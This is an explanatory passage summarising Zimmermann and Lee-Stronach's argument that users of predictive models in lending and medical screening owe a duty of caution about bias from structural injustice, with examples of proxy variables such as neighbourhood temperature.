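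Deleting race and sex from the data doesn't solve the problem of bias, because other facts can stand in for them, and some are harder to spot than a ZIP code. In American cities, neighbourhoods where lenders once refused loans because of race are often hotter today, since they have more pavement and fewer trees. If temperature predicted repayment, a model that used it could continue the old discrimination. Without race in the data, this would also be harder to notice.

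Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach instead want decision-makers to look for information about how injustice has affected people, and to be careful about acting on the model's output. If a model rates a borrower as high risk, the lender should consider alternatives to refusal, such as a different interest rate. It should also ask how a refusal would affect the borrower and whether its own staff might be biased. If the effect of injustice remains unclear, the lender should suspend judgement, give the borrower the benefit of the doubt and seek more information, as long as that doesn't invade the borrower's privacy too much.

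Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach respond to the objection that nobody would ever decide anything, since injustice affects so many cases. They argue that avoiding injustice on a huge scale matters far more than deciding quickly, and that people can suspend belief and still act. A lender could approve more loans to disadvantaged groups, or treat its refusals as provisional and reconsider them when it learns more.

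A duty to be cautious has an advantage over a duty to correct, because a loan officer can be cautious without knowing which source of bias affected the data or which measure of fairness is best. Caution also suits accurate data, which may contain no false records to correct.

Giving people the benefit of the doubt works less well in a clinic than in lending. For a borrower it means making the loan, but it isn't clear what it would mean for a patient who may have cancer, since a missed tumour and a needless biopsy both do harm. A cautious human also doesn't always improve on the model. In the screening example, clinicians are wrong about 35 per cent of group B and the uncorrected tool is wrong about 30 per cent, so doctors who overruled it would make more mistakes. People also tend to defer to a model's predictions, and a doctor with hundreds of scans to read has little time to consider each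 one.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want designers, as well as users, to take the effects of structural injustice into account. Users need to know where a model is unreliable to know when to be cautious. A clinic that knows its classifier misses tumours on dark skin can send patients with dark skin to a dermatologist. If the developer never checked, the clinic would have to distrust every result equally or trust them all.
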